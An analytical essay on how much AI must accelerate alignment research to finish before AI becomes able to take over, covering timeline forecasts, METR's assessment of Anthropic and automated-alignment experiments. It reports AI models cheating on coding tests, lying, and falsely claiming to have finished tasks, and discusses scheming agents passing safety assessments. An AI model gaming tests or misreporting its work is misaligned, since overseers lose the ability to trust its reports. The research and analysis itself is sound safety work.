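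Preparation can also speed up the research from start to finish. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* suggests that a notable part of the value of present-day research may come from learning enough about the problem to make it easier to automate later, for instance by having well-defined questions ready for AI systems. If better preparation made the research 10% faster throughout the 18 months, it would add about as much progress as today's researchers would make in a year without AI.

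Since the last months are so productive, developers gain a lot by extending that period. Suppose they stop advancing capabilities at the end of month 12, when the speed-up is 8×, and keep using the models they have. They still have 5.7 years of work left, which takes eight and a half months at that speed. They finish two to three months later than they would have without the pause, but they stay six months of capability growth away from the danger threshold instead of coming within two days of it.

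### How much research a lead could buy

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* analyses this kind of pause with a toy model. A cautious coalition of developers, some months ahead of its rivals, keeps advancing until further progress would bring a significant risk of AI takeover. It then stops and devotes all its effort to alignment research until the rivals catch up, so the length of its lead is the time it has for this research.

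The author estimates how much research AI could do in that time by supposing that the coalition trained its model for a year on a quarter of the graphics and AI chips that existed in early 2023. On the same chips, it could run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens (short pieces of text) a second. The author assumes that 100 tokens yield as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's time, and that ten copies split those tokens evenly. At 50 tokens a second, each copy finishes its ten in a fifth of a second, so the group works five times as fast as a person. The copies also work around the clock, while people work about a third of the time, so each group does in one month what one person would do in 15.

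The author concludes that every month of lead is worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. On these assumptions, the number of researchers should probably be higher, because each group of ten uses 500 tokens a second and 20 million tokens a second would be enough for 40,000 groups. But the author admits to more or less making up the figure of 100 tokens, and changing it would alter the answer just as easily.

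When there is a deadline, the speed of each researcher, who does 15 months of work in a month, may matter more than having 15,000 of them. If only faster thinking helped, and extra researchers did not, the speed-up would be 15×, and ten years of work would take eight months. If extra researchers did help, a shorter lead would be enough. The author also considers a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power over four months. The coalition could then run the equivalent of 1.5 million researchers, but each would still do only 15 months of work in a month.

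Even 15× could be optimistic. If the methods for keeping the AIs aligned depend on human supervision, research can go no faster than a few comparatively slow people can supervise it. For example, AI researchers might invent new programming languages and write enormous programs in them, while a person tries to judge whether one line introduces a security flaw. Rivals might also steal the model, which would wipe out the lead at once. And the coalition would have to be confident that its AIs were safe to use, which is a stricter requirement than their being safe.

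### Having capable AI and still running out of time

Carlsmith gives two broad reasons why a developer with an alignment MVP could still fail to solve the problem. Research at the level of top human experts might not be enough in any amount, even if the AIs first used it to build somewhat more capable helpers. Or such research might be enough, but the developer doesn't do as much as is needed.

If no amount is enough, W has no finite value, so no speed-up can satisfy the condition. Carlsmith thinks people would then have to avoid building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating human brains on computers.

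Even if some amount is enough, the developer may still run out of time, or fail to give the work enough computing power, staff time or attention from its leaders. Too little time reduces T and too few resources reduce a, and either can leave a × T short of W. Carlsmith considers these failures extremely serious. He says he has no fancy answer to them, and that developers have to make the investment and create the time.

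Carlsmith also points out that it matters how early the capable AI arrives. Suppose, in the example of the growing speed-up, that AI matches top human researchers when the speed-up reaches 10×. Only about four months remain at that point, and researchers make 4.3 years of progress in that time. If they began with ten years of work, they can finish only because they have already done more than half of it with help from weaker AI. Carlsmith expects weaker AI to help in this way, including with research on detecting and preventing scheming.

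A similar timing problem affects one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope. Alignment research is hard to automate partly because it is hard to judge whether research is good, a problem that other sciences share. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it, and alignment researchers could benefit from their solutions. But Carlsmith warns that automation across the sciences might come too late in an intelligence explosion, after alignment researchers have lost much of the time they needed.

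Automation does reduce how long developers would have to hold back. The company in the first example, with ten years of work left and a one-year window, would be 18 months short with a 4× speed-up and nine years short without AI help. Carlsmith wants to automate alignment research in large part because he doubts that the world could manage very long periods of restraint. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to attempt a huge amount of automated research frantically in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

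### What the condition assumes

All these calculations assume that researchers know T. A company might plan for a 12-month window and achieve the 10× speed-up it needs to complete ten years of work. If AI reaches the danger threshold after six months, the company will have done only half of that work.

They also assume that researchers know W and can tell when they have reduced it. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good. AI could produce a lot of conceptual research without anyone knowing how much progress it made. Some results might also reveal new problems, which would increase W.

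The condition applies the same speed-up to all of the work, but some parts can speed up much more than others. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI makes the coding in AI research about 100 times as fast, but research as a whole goes only five times as fast because people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* criticizes the forecast. For alignment, a single experiment that has to run for a year would make a six-month window too short, however fast everything else went.

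Finally, this calculation assumes that the date of dangerous capability stays fixed while alignment research speeds up. But the AI that speeds up alignment research may also speed up capabilities research. If it cut an 18-month window to nine months, researchers with ten years of alignment work to do would need a speed-up of 13.3× instead of 6.7×.

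## How long the window is expected to last

To calculate the required speed-up, a developer has to estimate the length of the window. Forecasters publish dates by which they expect AI to reach various milestones, but rarely the length of the window, which is the time between two such dates. People who agree about how fast AI will improve can therefore disagree about the length of the window because they have different milestones in mind.

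### What opens and closes the window

The AI Futures Project forecasts three milestones that could mark either end of the window. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Superhuman AI Researcher usually comes between them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

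Suppose AI doubles the speed of a company's alignment research in January 2027. The company has a Superhuman AI Researcher in September 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in March 2028. In July 2028 it builds a system that could take over despite the company's precautions. On this hypothetical timeline, the window could last from 6 to 18 months, depending on which milestones mark its start and end.

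| Window opens when | Closes at Superhuman AI Researcher | Closes at Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Closes when AI could take over despite precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research goes twice as fast | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | n/a | 6 months | 10 months |

The choice of milestones alone can therefore triple the required speed-up.

The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher serves as a deadline because companies would probably use it to build its successors. The system itself might be unable to take over anything, since the definition covers only AI research. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build better AI would put people in an extremely bad position. If so, researchers must finish the alignment work needed to trust the system with building its successors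 before it starts. A company that didn't use it this way would have longer.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI would be much closer to the danger threshold, because it would match top experts at hacking, persuasion and planning as well as research. But it would also have all the ability that Carlsmith's alignment MVP needs. Someone who thinks AI becomes useful enough only when it can do everything an alignment researcher does might say the window opens at this milestone. If they also think such a system could escape any precautions, they would say the window closes at the same point, so they would expect no window at all.

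The third closing event, the ability to take over despite precautions, matches the definition of the danger threshold. It is also the hardest to forecast, because it depends on the precautions as well as the AI. Commentators often talk instead about losing control, which has several meanings. thezvi distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice, from a visible AI takeover and from human extinction. He also quotes roon, who works at OpenAI, complaining that some people use "losing control" as a euphemism for extinction while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Alignment researchers need to finish before the point of no return, which could pass without anyone noticing.

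### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts of these milestones, and has revised them several times since releasing its new model in December 2025. The model estimates how much effective computing power developers need for an Automated Coder, and simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Until August 2026, the forecasters based the compute requirement on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person.

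The table gives each forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder, with the 10th and 90th percentiles where available.

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

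In April, newer data from METR showed time horizons growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Their median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier at the same time, roughly as far as the dates for the Automated Coder. So although both milestones seemed much nearer, the time between the median dates had hardly changed.

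By August the group had become less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. They prefer coding uplift.

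In a simplified version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo starts from his estimate that AI currently makes these engineers twice as fast. He assumes that the gain (the uplift minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20×. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, so the date is May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. That doubling time gives November 2027.

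All three methods produced fairly similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the forecasts are very wide, especially Lifland's, which stretches from 2027 to 2070. They also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so the milestones will arrive later if companies or governments slow development.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later, the forecasters changed their minds again, mostly because of METR's study of AI research inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and past gains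 in algorithmic efficiency. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very uncertain about this and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3× or 3×.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

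The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1× to 2.9×, and that METR got 1.4× when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that this number may be lower because earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The index may also exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

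The 1.9× estimate covers acceleration from every cause. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that the computing power used to train models was not growing faster than before, which rules that out as an explanation. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little effort and a company does not speed up as much as its individual workers do.

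Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

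The study also bears on whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for AI that doubles the pace of research. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thinks these models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said Anthropic's public risk report in August had on the whole understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, goes further, saying it looks as if Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

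METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Without a bottleneck, more capable models could speed up AI research further, which would shorten the time between milestones.

### Why the forecasters now expect 2027

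Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is roughly what crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1× to 1.9× gives. They point out that, because research has bottlenecks, speeding up all progress by 1.7× is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

The figure surprised them, since in August even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7× or more by November below 4%. That month they had also judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland had helped write the year before. If METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is now five months ahead of that scenario.

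The forecasters tried several ways of predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that reach 1.7× in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
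| Extending Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The forecasters treat it as one of the main things AI still needs before it can replace human researchers.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the full model and is probably the least reliable. This much acceleration was very unlikely under the model, so few simulations matched it, and the forecasters kept only those. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2× in May 2026, arrival came later in the remaining simulations. Lifland and colleagues call their attempt to explain the model's error highly preliminary.

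The methods do not provide six independent reasons to expect 2027, because several rely on data from Anthropic and METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasters. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3× or 3×. If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, it has sped up progress by about 1.24× in the first case, not 1.7×, and by about 2.6× in the second.

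All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median was previously around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

These forecasts also imply a minimum chance that the window will be short. As far as anyone knows, no Superhuman AI Researcher existed when the group published on 10 November 2026. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028, the two milestones will therefore be less than 14 months apart. So the forecaster with the lowest figure should give at least a 35% chance to a gap that short, and the one with the highest at least 65%. The true chances are higher, because both milestones could also arrive close together after 2027.

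A developer that planned to start using AI seriously for alignment once it had a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that considered Top-Expert-Dominating AI dangerous, would therefore have to take the possibility of a window of about a year very seriously. If ten years of work remained, finishing it in a 14-month window would require a speed-up of about 8.6×.

### Other views of the time left

Before METR's study, Cotra estimated that perhaps a year or less would pass between AI automating AI research and the arrival of superintelligence that people cannot control. This interval can serve as a window without further calculation.

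Other recent warnings give time frames that start from the present. Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of lectures on the situation in November 2026. According to thezvi, he also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress was on course to become very rapid very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

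Lifland named a period he worries about, and Christiano, on thezvi's account, described a potential outcome, so neither figure is an average or a full forecast. Each figure equals the time left in the window only if AI is already useful enough for alignment research. If AI becomes useful enough in four months and a takeover becomes possible in ten, the window is six months long.

Thezvi thinks people should shorten their timelines, but that some are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50%, though not far under. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027.

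He also argues that much of the sudden change in other people's forecasts corrects an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months, so he thinks METR's report should not have changed anyone's forecast much. If he is right, the large revision in November happened more because forecasters had given too little weight to the companies' statements than because AI development suddenly changed.

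In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the fast forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. Google, like OpenAI, has now released figures on how often AI completes the tasks its staff give it. From the two companies' data, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

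Estimates based on benchmarks are far higher. Naam finds that time horizons estimated from capability scores are 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. The estimate in the original AI 2027 scenario is too high by a factor of more than 100. Forecasters had expected a gap of perhaps as much as tenfold, because experts often finish tasks much faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses.

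A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take about 20 months if AI's time horizon on real work doubled every four months, as the AI Futures Project assumed for benchmarks. Naam's more serious objection is that time horizons on real work are not growing this fast. Between June and October 2026, the time horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict, so the gap is widening.

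Naam's figures do not necessarily conflict with METR's. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and less through fully autonomous contributions. An assistant that often fails at hour-long tasks can still save a researcher time if the researcher notices the failures and tries again. But a developer who wants AI to do long projects unsupervised needs the reliability that Naam finds lacking. His data are therefore stronger evidence against the early arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher than against METR's estimate of today's acceleration.

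He also questions how much of Anthropic's faster progress is due to AI. He notes that the company was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but developers also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, and outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted so much.

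The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters also expects slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. If these slower forecasts are right, developers have more time to prepare, but the window is not necessarily long. Someone could expect AI to take another 20 years to become useful for alignment research, and then only three months to become dangerous. Slower progress lengthens the window only if it continues after AI has become useful enough. Naam's data cover the period before that point, when people still do most AI research, and progress might move at a very different speed once AI has taken over that work.

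### Why the average length misleads

When forecasts differ this much, a plan that fits the average window can still have a large chance of failing. Suppose the window is equally likely to last six months or 30 months, so the average is 18 months. Ten years of alignment work remain, and AI makes the research ten times as fast, so the researchers need 12 months to finish. That is six months less than the average window, but there is a 50% chance that the window lasts only six months, in which case they will have done only five years of the work when AI becomes dangerous.

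The surplus in a long window cannot make up for this shortfall. In 30 months the researchers could do 25 years of work, which raises the average over short and long windows to 15 years, well above the ten they need. But only the first ten years of work count toward meeting the deadline, and the other 15 don't help if the window turns out to be short.

A moderately higher speed-up would not improve the odds either. The researchers need a 4× speed-up to finish in 30 months and 20× to finish in six, so anything from 4× to just under 20× gives them the same 50% chance. A company that went from 5× to 15× would finish much sooner in the long window but still fail in the short one.

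A relative definition should therefore state a probability of finishing. Using the same symbols as before, AI is useful enough if

P(a × T ≥ W) ≥ p,

where P means "the probability that" and p is the chance of success that the developer requires. When only the length of the window is uncertain, one can find the answer by looking for the length that the window has a probability p of reaching, and dividing W by that length.

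Suppose the window is equally likely to last 3, 6, 12, 24 or 48 months, and ten years of work remain.

| Required chance of finishing | Window to plan for | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 months | 2.5× |
| 40% | 24 months | 5× |
| 60% | 12 months | 10× |
| 80% | 6 months | 20× |
| 100% | 3 months | 40× |

The average window here is 18.6 months. A speed-up of about 6.5×, which is enough for a window of that length, gives the developer only a 40% chance of finishing. For an 80% chance, the developer needs about three times that speed-up.

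Averages are particularly unhelpful when a forecast has a long tail. In August, Lifland thought an Automated Coder was as likely to arrive before January 2030 as after it, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Those late dates pull the average far past 2030, though they make no difference to what happens if one arrives in 2027. A small chance that progress stalls for decades just after AI becomes useful could skew a forecast of the window's length in the same way.

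Subtracting one expected date from another can also hide the risk of a short window. Suppose the window opens in January 2027 and closes in July 2027 in the six-month case, and opens in January 2030 and closes in July 2032 in the 30-month case. The average dates are mid-2028 and January 2030, which give an 18-month window that matches neither case. An early opening may well go with a short window, since whatever makes AI useful early could also make it dangerous soon afterwards.

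If they are linked, a developer learns something about the length of the window from the date it opens. In this example, a company whose AI becomes useful in January 2027 should realise at once that it has six months and needs a 20× speed-up. If AI is still not useful enough at the start of 2028, the company can expect the window to last 30 months once it opens, and a 4× speed-up will be enough. Thezvi makes a similar point about planning for 2027. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that developers have longer, or if it has no fallback in case they do.

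## How much alignment work is left, and how much of it can be hurried

Forecasters disagree about how long the window will last, but they can name the events that would open and close it. The outstanding work, W, is harder to estimate because researchers have not agreed on what would count as finishing. W also changes as AI becomes more capable, since newer systems may fail in new ways. Some of the work may also have to happen in a fixed order, so a company whose AI does most of it very quickly might still not finish before the window closes.

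### A finish line that moves

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He says it was not obvious that models would stay aligned when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Several early ones were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher stresses how hard the problem is but accepts that most current language models are pretty well aligned.

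People can therefore agree about today's models and still choose very different values of W. Good behaviour in current models is evidence that little work remains on similar systems, but it is weaker evidence about systems that could deceive their testers or find options no tester had thought of.

The amount of work left also depends on how much risk a developer will accept. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. A developer willing to accept 7% has less work left than one that insists on 1%. One could also count the work in halvings of the hazard (the monthly chance of a catastrophe), which does not require deciding how low the risk must be before the work is done.

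Even with an agreed standard, the amount of work can grow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But alignment has not kept up with the stakes, which rise with capability, and models are still not fully robust against people who try to make them misbehave.

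Suppose W is ten years when the window opens, and growing capability adds another g years of work in each calendar year. Over a window of length T, researchers have to do W + g × T years of work, so

required speed-up = W / T + g.

If the window lasts 18 months and each year adds four years of new alignment work (g = 4), the required speed-up rises from 6.7× to 10.7×. With a three-year window it would be 7.3×, because the original ten years of work would be spread over more time, although more new work would also arrive. A developer gains more if it lengthens the window by slowing capability growth, because that also lowers g.

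### Aligning the next system or all of them

In 2023 Leike said he did not know how to align a superintelligence and doubted that anyone alive could work it out. He argued that people only needed to align the next generation of AI, which he thought was a substantially easier problem, and could then use that generation to help align the one after it.

For a developer following this plan, W is small at each step, but the developer has to finish in time at every step. Suppose aligning the next system takes two years of work, and the developer has six months and a speed-up of 4×, which is just enough. The new system raises the speed-up to 8×, but its successor is harder to align and needs four years of work. With another six months, the developer would again finish exactly on time. If faster AI development leaves only four months, the developer completes only 2.7 of the four years of work.

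Small risks also add up over successive systems. If a developer is 99% sure at each step that the new system is aligned, and the risks are independent, the chance that ten systems in a row are aligned is about 90%. To be 99% sure of the whole sequence, the developer needs to be about 99.9% sure at each step, which means more work on every system.

The developer could count only the alignment work up to and including the first system it trusts to carry on without people, the stage Redwood calls deferring. It would then not have to align every later system itself. But the work on that system would be harder, because the developer would have to establish that the system can align a successor and would recognise when it could not.

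### A safety assessment for each new system

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, specifies what each step should produce. Copies of one AI, Agent N, work with people to gather evidence about its successor, Agent N+1, and use it to compile an *overall safety assessment*, a calibrated estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If such estimates are calibrated, then among many agents rated 95% likely not to be scheming, about 95% are in fact not scheming.

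If the assessment shows a low enough risk, the company deploys Agent N+1, which joins the work on Agent N+2. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2.

For each step, W is then the work needed to produce a calibrated assessment that shows low risk. If researchers fail to find a way to align Agent N+1 but know they have failed, the company can hold the agent back. The four researchers worry more about a convincing but wrong assessment, because the company would then believe that no work remained and could deploy a dangerous system while years of work remained.

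They argue that this could happen even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the research. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgement on them is systematically flawed. For example, nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real opportunity to cause a disaster and watch what it does. Researchers instead test its honesty, look at its internal workings or experiment on weaker models, and then have to judge what the results imply about the powerful one. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, similarly suggests that alignment may be harder to automate because it may lack tasks where researchers can try something, safely observe the outcome and update.

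Combining the evidence also takes judgement. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that an agent is scheming, and then ten studies find no sign of it. Each study had no chance of a false alarm, but a 50% chance of missing a scheming agent. If the studies' errors are independent, all ten would miss a scheming agent only one time in 1,024, and the chance that this agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

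Now suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance the theory is wrong in a way that would let any scheming agent pass. A scheming agent would pass all ten studies about 10% of the time. The chance that the agent that passed them is scheming is therefore about 9%, some 90 times higher than before. Another hundred studies based on the same theory would hardly change that figure, but one good test of the theory might.

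### Are AI researchers' errors harder to catch?

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, so the paper's case depends on its claim that errors in AI-generated research will be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some errors will also be unlike any a person would make. For instance, an agent might put "scheming" in the name of a test file, where the model being tested could see it. Copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, and reviewers will have to hurry through far more research. Eventually, some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

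The experiment with automated alignment researchers provides some evidence that AI agents tend to propose similar ideas. When they tried to reduce sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which was already a known technique. On power seeking, 95% used a single family of methods. The similarity did little harm in the experiment, because benchmarks showed which methods worked. In an overall safety assessment, it could mean that ten studies provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would.

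There is less evidence that people will fail to notice the errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both figures include only behavior that someone caught. The four researchers accept that many such errors are currently easy to catch, so their claim is mainly a prediction about harder tasks and more capable agents. Counting mistakes is not enough to test that prediction, because the count leaves out the ones everybody missed.

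Some online commenters on the paper replied that decision-makers would know AI research contained hidden errors and would give it less weight. This would reduce the danger of overconfidence, but also the speed-up. If AI produces 40 times as much research and people can rely on each result only a quarter as much, the gain is closer to 10× than 40×. If people share a mistaken assumption with the AI, the gain may be much smaller.

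The paper considers two ways to train agents for this kind of work. Developers could train them on related tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they would struggle to tell whether it had. They could also use scalable oversight, which breaks a difficult judgement into pieces that people can assess, but existing methods don't include a way to combine those assessments when their errors are correlated. Solving these problems is part of W, and a developer needs to do it early because until then it cannot tell how much the rest of the AI's research has achieved.

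### Ten failures with known tests

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 suggest which kinds of alignment work AI can already speed up. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested their automated alignment researchers on ten known failures. The paper version's title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, receive a score and post the result for the other agents to read. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result the method had closed. If a model got 60% on a benchmark before training and 90% afterwards, the method had closed three quarters of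 the gap. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising their own methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the participants received $150.

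The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People submitted an idea without being able to test and improve it, while the agents reported the best of roughly 150 attempts, which benefits from luck as well as skill. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human researchers. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

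In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This resembles the plan to have each generation align the next, but the capability gap between the two models was very small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158. The agent also spent those 60 hours improving results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the comparison with the released model probably overstates how well the agent did.

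The results suggest that AI can quickly reduce the part of W that consists of fixing failures with good tests. They do not measure how large that part is, so closing 65% of the gap on ten failures does not necessarily complete 65% of the remaining work.

The speed might not last either. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that harder failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each experiment would take much longer. If five agents share 150 attempts equally, each makes 30 attempts, which takes 15 hours of model training at half an hour per attempt. If an attempt took three days, the same search would take 90 days, about half of a six-month window.

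### Two questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research that no benchmark could grade. It gave them the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One author of each paper graded the agent's attempt like a conference submission.

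One question, closely related to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, as in the main benchmark experiment. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments.

The agents handled the engineering with almost no human help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, which are both clear rejections. The graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and much like the graders' own early approaches. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the ambitious ideas too soon. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration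 but settled on an approach after five.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

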